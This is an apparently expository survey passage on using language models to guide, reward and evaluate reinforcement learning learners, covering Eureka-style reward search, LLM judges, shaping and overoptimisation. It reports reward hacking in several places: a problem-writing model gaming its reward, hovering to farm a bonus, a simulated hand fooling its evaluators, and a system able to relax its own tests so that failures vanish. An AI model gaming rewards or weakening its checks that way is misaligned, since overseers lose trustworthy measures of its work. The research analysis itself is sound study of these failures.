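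If the plan is bad, the learner may get better at following it without getting better at the task, for instance by building infrastructure and never gathering anything. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) partially protects against this. A language model lists subgoals from a description of the starting state, and the learner receives the current subgoal along with its usual input. The model also scores progress, and these scores are included in the reward in a form that cannot change which policies are optimal, even if the scores are wrong. The subgoals themselves can still be bad. The designer must also choose whether a signal from the environment, a trained classifier or the language model decides when a subgoal is complete. If the language model decides, a mistake can move the learner on too soon.

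Another system called *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write strategies for games, for example as a short program that estimates each player's chance of winning. The system plays the strategies against each other, and the language model revises them based on the results. The system stores the versions in a tree and searches it for promising ones to revise next. To choose a move during a game, it runs a second search that looks several moves ahead and uses the strategy to evaluate the positions. This process improves the text of the strategy, and there is no separate learner for the language model to supervise.

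*DYSTIL* (Wang, McKeown and Ying, 2025) uses written strategies to train a learner, an 8-billion-parameter language model that moves through small grid worlds. In one of these worlds, it has to reach a green square without hitting moving balls. GPT-4o, a larger model, reads five expert demonstrations and writes a list of rules, such as when it is safe to move forward. The learner receives this list with every observation. It first learns to imitate the expert and then improves through reinforcement learning.

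During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o revises the list of rules in every cycle. The program selects the actions that turned out worst relative to the learner's predictions, and GPT-4o uses them to correct, add or delete rules. Because a revision can make the list worse, Wang and colleagues train two copies of the learner, one with the old list and one with the new, and keep the copy that earns more reward. This removes rules that lower the reward, but it would keep a rule that raises it in a way people would object to.

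Averaged over four tasks, the learner succeeded in 40.75 per cent of attempts, compared with 19 per cent for the same model trained without written strategies. When Wang and colleagues kept the first list of strategies throughout, the success rate was 33 per cent, so most of the gain came from that list and the rest from revising it.

Wang and colleagues also value the list as a way to see the strategy behind the policy. This is only partly justified, because the list shows what GPT-4o told the learner to do, and the learner may do something else. The list also remains in the learner's input after training, so freezing it, as in this experiment, does not show how much of it the learner's weights have absorbed. They would have to remove the list to test that.

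A tutor can also suggest individual moves. It reads a description of the current position and returns one action. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors*, Toral and Lazebnik (2025) tested this in 54 configurations, combining three games (Blackjack, Snake and Connect Four), three learning algorithms and three language models, with and without the reuse of earlier advice.

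At first, the learner takes every action from the tutor. The chance that it asks the tutor then falls steadily to one in ten and stays there until training ends. In Blackjack the decline takes 3,000 of the 15,000 steps, so the tutor supplies about 2,850 actions, or 19 per cent of the total. If the tutor suggests an illegal move, the program asks again, but it accepts any legal move, however bad.

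Toral and Lazebnik conclude that tutors generally speed up learning, but their results only weakly support this. The average area under the learning curve, scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.606 with DeepSeek-R1 as tutor, 0.580 with Vicuna and 0.543 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.581 without a tutor. Only DeepSeek-R1 beat the baseline, and each configuration was run just three times. The curves may also overstate what the learner has learned, because the reward they show was collected during training and partly earned by the tutor's own moves.

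Any gain is in the number of training steps, because waiting for the tutor's answers makes training take considerably longer in real time. To reduce the waiting, the program can store the advice for a position and reuse it up to three times. With DeepSeek-R1, this saved 46 to 596 minutes, depending on the game, but made learning less stable. One likely reason is that the learner can now receive the same bad suggestion four times.

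*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises earlier methods for calling a language model too often, in this case to generate goals for the learner to explore. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) reduces the number of calls by having a language model review the learner's recent behaviour and set the probabilities with which the learner tries each action over a series of episodes. However, this guidance cannot respond to a particular position, and a mistake lasts until the next review.

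### Choosing the practice problems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to judge what another should practise on. The learner, called the Solver, is a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It tries to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. For each unsolved problem, a second model, the Conjecturer, writes a related but easier one, and the Solver makes eight attempts at it. A third model, the Guide, scores how relevant the new problem is and how clearly it is stated. All three start from the same model, but the Guide does not learn during the run.

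The Conjecturer's reward for a new problem is the product of two numbers:

$$R_{\text{synth}} = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is 1 minus the Solver's success rate, except that it is 0 if the Solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent. Suppose the Solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts at a convoluted problem and 4 of 8 at a clear one, and neither is among the easiest 30 per cent. $R_{\text{solve}}$ is then 0.75 for the convoluted problem and 0.5 for the clear one. If the Guide scores the two problems 0.2 and 0.9, multiplying by those scores gives 0.15 and 0.45, so the clear problem now ranks higher.

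Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to hack its reward. More than 80 per cent of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Solver got more problems it could solve and practise on, but it solved fewer of the original ones.

The measured benefit of the Guide is small. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the original problems the Solver would eventually solve, and got 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. These estimates can vary by 1.1 points, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Basing new problems on unsolved ones seems to matter more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and this link to unsolved problems, the method did no better than ordinary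 reinforcement learning.

A wrong score from the Guide wastes the Solver's practice, but it cannot earn the Solver a reward for a false proof, because Lean checks the proofs independently. The Guide also depends on human judgement. In a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems for flaws and told the Guide to mark down problems that had them. They expect the hardest problems to need a Guide that also learns.

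For a robot, as they point out, the Conjecturer would have to supply a simulated environment and a reward function with each goal. Choosing the tasks could help to expose a wrong goal. If an arm has learned to head for the upper right instead of the target, a supervisor that controls the target's position can reveal the mistake by putting the target in the lower left. But a rule like $R_{\text{solve}}$ could discard these tasks, because the arm would fail them every time and the rule would give them a score of 0 for being too hard.

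### Testing the learner without guidance

The designs differ most in whether the language model is still needed once training is over.

| Design | Channel of influence | Learner | Measured gain | Supervising model needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hösch and colleagues | Choice of skill, twice a second | Four small networks, already trained | 67.0% wins to 19.2% against a single network; no gain over fixed rules | Yes, throughout every match |
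| Wu and colleagues | New direction when stuck | Language models, not trained further | 75.0% with, 33.3% without (Olympiad, GPT-5.2) | Yes, no training takes place |
| Ruiz Luyten and colleagues | Plans turned into rewards | Reinforcement learning agent | Faster convergence than PPO | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Written rules | Language model | 40.75% success with, 19% without | No, but its rules stay in the input |
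| Toral and Lazebnik | Suggested moves | Game-playing networks | 0.606 with the best tutor, 0.581 without | No |
| Bailey and colleagues | Scores for practice problems | Language model | 67.1% with the Guide, 65.5% without (estimates) | No |

A learner that does well under guidance may owe its success to the guidance. In Hösch and colleagues' game, the fighting network's reward contains nothing about the zone, so it gives the network no incentive to go there. The team holds the zone because the language model switches skills at suitable moments, though someone who saw only the matches could easily conclude that the networks had learned to hold it themselves.

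The obvious check is to remove the guidance and test the learner again. If the learner has never acted alone, failure is hard to interpret because the missing input is itself unfamiliar. Withdrawing the guidance before training ends makes the test fairer. According to Toral and Lazebnik, some earlier tutoring methods reduce the chance of asking for guidance to zero, whereas theirs stops at one in ten.

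When a supervising model chooses a learner's tasks, the learner needs to be tested on tasks the supervisor did not choose. Bailey and colleagues count how many of the original problems the Solver solves, and the Conjecturer did not write these. But the Solver also trains on them, and each one counts as solved after a single success. This measure suits their aim of solving a fixed set of problems, but it gives little evidence of how reliably the Solver would handle new ones.

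Testers can learn more about what a learner has learned by giving it deliberately bad guidance than by giving it none. Suppose a language model plans the robot arm's route as a series of intermediate points, and the arm reaches its target safely in 90 per cent of episodes. The arm could achieve that rate by having learned to avoid obstacles, or by only having learned to move to the next point while the language model plans around every obstacle. A tester can check which by placing the next point directly behind an obstacle. An arm that only follows the points will collide with the obstacle, while one that has learned to avoid obstacles will go round it.

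## Writing or scoring the learner's reward

A supervising model has the most influence on a learner when it supplies the reward. Rao and Advani's Manager could change the weights of reward terms that people had written. In other systems, the language model decides what earns reward. It can write the reward as a program, which then scores the learner without further help from the model, or it can score the learner's behaviour itself.

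### Reward programs that a language model writes and revises

Most systems of the first kind follow the loop that Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Eureka* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, without any reward code it contained. Each round then had four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python. Each had to report its components separately, for instance a payment for turning an object towards its goal position and a charge for spinning it too fast.
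2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on each function.
3. A fixed *task metric*, such as running speed or success rate, measured the policies, and the program kept the function that had produced the best one.
4. GPT-4 received this function along with the *reward reflection*, a text summary of how each component and the task metric had changed during training, and wrote the next 16 functions.

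Each search took five rounds, or 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. The reflection matters because a single final score does not show which reward component is causing a problem. If a component barely changes during training, the learner is probably getting no useful guidance from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues reduced the reflection to the task metric alone, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

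Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, GPT-4's reward functions did better than those written by the tasks' designers on 83 per cent, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The training settings had been tuned to suit the designers' rewards, which gave the designers an advantage. However, GPT-4's functions were selected by a long search on the same task metric used for the comparison, and the designers had not necessarily tuned theirs to that metric, which favoured GPT-4.

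The task metric came with the benchmarks, so people still defined success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also points out that Eureka's search depends on having such a metric beforehand. Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that the metric can leave out qualities that people want. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people then compared videos of the new runner and the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the new runner, which had a safer and more stable gait. It was also slightly slower, so a search for speed alone would have rejected it.

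### How much the later systems add

Later systems mostly change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the reward functions in a tree, so the language model can return to an older version or combine parts of several good ones. *MLREF* keeps a pool of reward components instead of whole functions. It weights each component partly by the language model's judgement and partly by how closely the component's value followed the learner's performance in the previous round. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, it goes back to the earlier pool.

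*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. Its agents set up the simulator, build the task, write the reward and tune the training, and each stage must pass a program's check before the next one begins.

All three compared their systems with Eureka under matched conditions. In the first four rows of the table, a score of 0 represents the result of training on the task metric alone, and 1 represents the result of training on the human-written reward. The other rows show success rates.

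| System | Tasks | Score | Eureka's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | Seven robot tasks | 2.68 | 2.00 |
| RF-Agent | The same, without the cabinet task | 1.34 | 1.19 |
| MLREF | The same seven tasks | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| MLREF | The same, without the cabinet task | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| MLREF | Ten two-handed tasks | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| HARBOR | Stacking three cubes | 0.885 | 0 |
| HARBOR | Putting an object in a drawer | 0.939 | 0 |
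| HARBOR | Lifting a box | 1.0 | 0.997 |
| HARBOR | Grasping with a robot hand | 0.967 | 0.935 |

Most of the first two systems' lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet with an arm. The human-written reward does badly on this task, with a raw score of 0.11 out of 1, so a policy that nearly always opens the cabinet scores about 14 on the human scale. The rows without the cabinet task are calculated from the published scores for the individual tasks. Without that task, RF-Agent keeps a modest lead, while MLREF falls slightly behind Eureka. RF-Agent's advantage is clearest with a weak language model, GPT-4o-mini, with which it scored 1.70 and Eureka scored 0.63.

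HARBOR's lead on stacking and the drawer is much larger. It is also more convincing, because all the systems used the same language model, task code and amount of time. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute the lead to the agents' ability to watch the learner's behaviour and to reusable advice that people had written in advance. By watching the learner, the agents detected, for instance, that the arm was hitting the drawer. The advice means that part of the gain comes from human expertise. For stacking, the useful advice was to build the reward in stages, each giving reward only after the arm has completed the previous one.

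In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic reran six published methods with matched amounts of training. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions and recombines them, generally performed best. Most other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also tested 30 design choices one at a time. Only four clearly helped, and all four were simple, such as summarising the feedback and showing the language model the last four rounds. They also found that later rounds help less and less, probably because the language model ends up adjusting the weights of the same few terms.

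A reward that works in a simulator can still fail on a real machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a reward that Eureka had found in simulation produced a policy that did not walk on a real four-legged robot. DrEureka, a 2024 extension, told the language model to consider safety and had it choose how much to vary friction and other physical conditions during training. Its best policy walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed version. Speed in simulation did not predict the first policy's failure, and a policy can raise that speed by overexerting the motors.

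### Scores from a language model

A program can only reward what its writer managed to define. Few people could write a formula for a natural gait, but a model that sees the movement might be able to judge it. The simplest method is to have the model rate each attempt, say from 0 to 1, and train the learner on the ratings. Another is to show it two attempts, A and B, and ask which is better. A second network, the *reward model*, then learns scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ that predict these choices:

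$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the judge should be equally likely to choose either option, and if A leads by 2 points, the judge should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score new attempts without calling the language model.

This avoids many calls to the language model, because even the robot arm goes through thousands of episodes in one training run. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) gives the same advantage for reward code, which needs no such calls during training.

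In a 2026 example of direct scoring, Bailey and colleagues' Guide produces scores that help to set another model's reward for writing practice problems. Recent systems for robots more often combine scoring with written reward code. In the Reward Design Agent (2026), a language model writes the reward code, and a model that can read images rates how fully the trained policy completed the task. This rating replaces the task metric used in Eureka, so the system can choose between reward programs without a human-written measure of success.

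*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives good evidence that this can work. The researchers improved the Reward Design Agent with a few simple changes, including showing the judge measurements from the simulator as well as images. The new version, ERA-U, ranked second across 21 tasks, behind ERA-S, which was identical except that it used the benchmark's own score instead of the model's ratings.

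The ratings were less dependable on tasks where success is hard to see. When two of the researchers rated videos themselves, their judgements of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score on simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly on assisting a patient (0.36) and on controlling a humanoid robot (0.26). In one patient task, a policy scored well at scratching an itch but pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Video does not show force, so a model that judges from images alone will probably miss this too.

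Scoring errors matter most when the learner is still bad at its task. Li, Luo and colleagues report that the best of 13 vision-language models at judging robot attempts had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Suppose it judges 77 per cent of each correctly and a learner succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The judge then accepts 77 successes and 207 failures, so nearly three quarters of the attempts it rewards are failures. Random mistakes mainly slow learning down, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as misses that look like grasps from a certain camera angle, training can teach the learner to repeat those misses.

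### A bonus that makes hovering pay

Some bonuses that look helpful change which policy is best, whoever supplies the reward. Suppose a robot arm rarely reaches its target, so a language model adds a bonus of 0.1 points for every step that the tip spends close to the target. The arm gets close after 40 of its 120 steps. If it touches the target straight away, it earns the success bonus of 5 points and the episode ends. If it hovers next to the target until time runs out, it earns 80 × 0.1 = 8 points. It could collect both by touching the target only in the last step, but its 14 inputs do not include a clock, so it cannot tell when that step comes. Training therefore favours hovering over touching the target.

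Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to the next state $s'$ as follows:

$$R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$R$ is the original reward. The potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number for how promising it is, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor by which the training algorithm reduces later rewards. The learner gains points when it enters a better state and loses them when it leaves. Over a whole episode, these added points cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states. If the last state always has a potential of 0, only the first state's potential remains, and it is fixed before the learner acts. Every policy's expected total reward then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

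In the example, the potential could be 1 close to the target and 0 everywhere else, including at the end of every episode. Without discounting, the arm then gains 1 point for coming close, gains nothing for staying there, and loses 1 point when the episode ends. Reaching the target is now worth 1 − 1 + 5 = 5 points, and hovering until time runs out is worth 1 − 1 = 0.

The rule about the last state is easy to get wrong. If the potential near the target were 6 and the program did not subtract it when time ran out, hovering there would earn 6 points, more than the 5 for reaching the target.

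Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form preserves the best policy, and that no other bonus based on the state, action and next state can guarantee this in every environment. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* uses this form for a language model's scores. This is a sensible limit on a supervising model, which can then guide the learner's search without changing the task. But the guarantee covers only the best policy. A poor potential can slow training so much that the learner never finds that policy, and no potential can correct a wrong original reward. Eureka lacks this protection because the code GPT-4 writes replaces the original reward completely.

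A supervisor can also test new reward code on old attempts. CARD, a 2025 system that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes in its comparison, stores earlier attempts and checks that a new reward function scores the successful ones above the failures. A stored case of hovering would expose the problem with the closeness bonus, because that failure would score 8 points and a success only 5. However, there may be no such case stored, because no learner had a reason to hover before the bonus existed.

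### Revising a reward until the metric improves

People also find rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described their method had adjusted the reward by hand until the learner drove satisfactorily. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines what can go wrong.

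Booth and colleagues found, in computational experiments and in a study with experts, that reward functions became overfitted to the learning algorithm and its settings. A reward that looks excellent with one learning rate can do badly with another. They also found that experts tend to judge how good each action is in each state, although the learner maximises the total reward over an episode. The closeness bonus is an example of this mistake, since each reward is reasonable on its own but the sum is wrong.

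An automated search can try far more reward functions than a person can. Eureka tries 80 in one search, and each extra attempt is another chance to find one that scores well on the metric by accident. *MLREF* reports this problem in versions of its system with parts removed, which often chose rewards that did well in validation but worse in the final test. The risk is greater if a supervising model changes the learning rate and the reward in the same run, because a reward it chose under the old settings may no longer be a good one.

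Keeping some rewards outside the search's control can limit the damage from a flawed reward function. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had one language model write 50 reward functions for training another on school mathematics. The top function rewarded writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. This invites padding, but every training run also included three rewards for correct answers and proper format that the search could not change. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, and more in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so simple padding does not seem to explain its success.

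With the best combination of rewards, accuracy rose from 43.8 to 66.0 per cent. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the rewards using the same 1,319 test questions, so the result is somewhat too high, though luck in picking the best of 50 would explain only a few points of the gain. The choice of rewards mattered a great deal, since accuracy fell to 2.4 per cent with a random set of five that included a harmful one, even with the three fixed rewards in place.

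A higher score also means little if the metric is easy to exploit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies for a humanoid robot that was supposed to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reference reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as those nine. A supervising model that revised its reward code until this score improved could reward the robot for the same kind of movement.

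### Overoptimisation

Optimising against an imperfect score can help at first and do harm later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in language models. Because human judgement is expensive, the study treated a large reward model's score as the true reward. It trained smaller reward models to imitate the large model's judgements, then optimised answers against one of these proxies and tracked the true reward.

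In the simpler of their two methods, *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. They measured its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers differ statistically from those the model would normally give. For best-of-n it is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the change in true reward closely followed the curve

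$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much the proxy helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly its errors outweigh that help. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true reward rises to 1.6 at $d = 2$, peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$, and falls back to zero, its starting value, at $d = 10$. The proxy's score can keep rising throughout, so someone who sees only that score cannot tell when the true reward has peaked.

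Under best-of-n, $d$ grows slowly with the number of answers. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives $d = 2$, and the best of 22,000 gives $d = 3$. Reaching the curve's peak in this example would take about 200 billion answers, so a real proxy that visibly fails under best-of-n must have a larger $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can reach much larger values of $d$. Its results fit a somewhat different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which also rises and then falls.

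These formulas describe language models with learned reward models, so the numbers may not apply to a robot arm, but the general pattern does occur in other learners. In experiments with reinforcement learning agents, larger networks and longer training often raised proxy scores and lowered true reward, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour. A reward with a small flaw may therefore seem safe while the learner is weak and fail once the learner improves.

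Testing the reward model before training is not enough. A later theoretical paper, *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024), shows that a reward model can have a low average error on its test data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. If hovering makes up only 1 in 1,000 of the arm's recorded attempts, the reward model can badly overrate it with little effect on the average error. But training steers the arm toward whatever the reward model rates highest, so the arm may eventually do little except hover. A low enough error rules this out, but how low depends on the data, and for a given error there can be realistic datasets on which the problem remains.

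### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Ideally, a proxy would be safe however hard the learner optimised it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The robot arm's altered weights fail this test because the higher success bonus and lower collision penalty favour the fast, collision-prone policy over the cautious one.

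Their main theorem is that almost no proxy is unhackable. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to the set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

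A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the weights fixed by the reward function. Expected reward therefore increases steadily in one direction in the space of these frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, some change to the policy will always raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. This holds even in a small region around a single policy, so keeping the learner close to its starting point does not help.

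Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy that leaves out some details, such as the arm's penalty for unnecessary movement, is usually unsafe, because a learner can gain a little on the remaining terms while doing much worse on the missing one. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, is safe because it shifts the value of all policies equally and so preserves their ranking.

Unhackable proxies exist for some restricted sets of policies. If the arm could choose only between the cautious policy and standing still, the altered weights would be harmless, because the cautious policy scores higher under both rewards. Any finite set of policies that behave differently has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. A neural network whose weights can vary continuously is not usually limited to a finite set of policies.

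The theorem means that nobody should expect a language model to write an imperfect reward that stays safe under any amount of training. It does not strictly apply to the robot arm, whose positions and velocities are continuous, and it does not imply that training will find a harmful policy. A hackable proxy can still be useful for a limited amount of optimisation, as the rising part of the overoptimisation curve shows.

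### Judging a reward by its own results

A supervising model that also writes the reward has no independent standard for judging the result. A rising reward shows that training works, but it would rise just as well if the reward were wrong. Suppose the language model takes "reach the target" to mean "stay close to the target". It adds a bonus for closeness, sees the reward climb from 5 to 8 points, and then rates videos of the arm hovering near the target as successful. The reward, the telemetry and the rating are all consistent because they rest on the same misunderstanding.

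Li, Luo and colleagues mention two mistakes of this kind that occurred in practice. A generated reward for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it, and a search produced pushing when the task was to pick something up. They also describe a system, GRS, in which a language model writes both a simulated task and its tests, and revises the two together. If a test fails, the model can make the failure disappear by either repairing the task or relaxing the test.

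ERA-U's results show that a model's ratings can still be accurate. But the system's own ratings were not enough to establish this or to reveal its failures. Benchmark scores that the system did not see provided the evidence of accuracy, and people found the failures by watching the policies.

In Eureka, the evaluation stays partly independent of the language model because people supply the task metric. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) creates a measure where none exists, for real robots that insert pins or cut cable ties. People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and an AI agent writes a program to tell them apart, for instance by checking from two camera angles that a strap has passed through its fastening. People then assess the program and ask for corrections. Once the program is final, the agents that improve the policy can change the training code as they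 like but cannot edit the program.

The agents reached success rates of up to 99 per cent by this measure. The test is fixed, so the agents cannot relax it, but a policy can still learn to pass it in a way that nobody intended. The original recordings cannot rule this out, because people made them before any policy had trained against the test. Checking would require watching and labelling a sample of the finished policy's attempts.

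## How supervision by a language model differs from supervision by people

People supervise machine learning by setting the task, labelling examples or comparing pieces of behaviour, reading training curves, and deciding when to change something or stop. The systems described so far use a language model for some of these jobs, and how well that works depends on the job. A language model can process thousands of measurements at any hour, but its only information about what people want is a description, and it tends to make the same mistakes as other language models.

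### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a reward formula. A person watched two clips of the learner's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, called them equal or skipped the pair. A reward model trained on these choices then supplied the reward. Some later systems also use a reward model trained on comparisons, but a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person.

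A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, adds that writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant movement. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later obtained a double backflip from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that evaluates a whole sequence of states. A model that scored each state separately failed because it could not count rotations.

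The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. A supervisor that checks a learner only once will miss behavior the learner develops afterwards, which is a good argument for a supervisor that is cheap enough to use throughout training.

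The simulated hand that fooled its evaluators by hovering in front of an object also comes from this project. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. More evaluators watching the original video would probably have made the same mistake.

### Coverage, speed and cost

The 900 comparisons involved 1,800 clips, or at most an hour of video, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model scored the rest. A language model can cover much more of a run, but usually through summaries. Rao and Advani's Manager receives success and collision rates from up to 200 episodes and never sees the arm move. These rates can show a rise in collisions that nobody could estimate from a few clips, but the Manager can miss a jerky movement that a person would spot at once.

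Neither people nor language models are fast enough to judge every action. The people in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. The language model in Hösch and colleagues' game is faster, but only because it is not allowed to reason, and the characters still act several times between its answers. Language models have a greater advantage over people in slower work. Fang and colleagues' early stopper checks a run every 15 minutes, day and night, which a person could hardly do for dozens of runs.

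Simple human judgements were affordable in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The difference in cost between people and language models is much larger when the supervisor must be an expert.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared language models with experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model or expert describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on one GPU and reports the result. This cycle repeats until either 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours in total have passed. The model's role resembles the Manager's, except that the model designs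 whole experiments.

The main measure, the *compute multiplier*, is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert baseline takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. At least two experts, from a total of 24, attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

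This is good evidence that a strong model can direct a series of training experiments at least as efficiently as a specialist. But every task came with a clear score that the experimenter could check quickly. In a further test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

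In almost all of these runs, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden score. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. A supervising model that must decide for itself what counts as success faces the same problem.

The experts were also better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another random seed. A supervisor that doesn't check for noise may keep changing a run's settings in response to chance. This is one reason to instruct it, as Rao and Advani do, to look for trends over at least two evaluations.

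Rao and Advani had no baseline, so they could not say how many of the Manager's correct predictions were easy. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run, and compared the predictions with a baseline that repeats the previous score. The baseline's error is 0.608 on their scale, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, so they can partly anticipate the effects of changes.

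Models do worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but were far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison treats the researchers' choices as correct, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts against the model. People do not fully agree on such questions. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time. For now, a sensible division of labour is for people to choose the problem and the measure of success and for a model to plan the experiments.

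### Knowing what people want, and seeing what happened

People can recognise what they want without being able to write it down. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to move forward. Human comparisons worked better than artificial ones calculated from the true reward, apparently because the evaluators were told to prefer a robot that stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, evaluators favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped the learner past a stage where random exploration rarely earns points.

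These evaluators had only a one- or two-sentence description, so they relied on everyday knowledge of bodies and cars. A language model has similar knowledge from text and may apply it well, but it has no wishes of its own to fall back on when the description is incomplete. A human supervisor who sees a robot move in a way that frightens people nearby may object even if nobody mentioned this in the description. The model has to infer this preference, and the telemetry it receives may contain nothing that would prompt it to do so.

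Human supervisors also miss some information. The original reward for several simulated robots penalized large torques, or turning forces, at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people cannot see torques in a video. A language model with access to torque measurements could enforce it. With a real robot, people can also hear a straining motor, feel a hot joint or notice that someone has moved a camera. The language model depends on the sensors, and it may not be able to tell a faulty sensor from a faulty learner.

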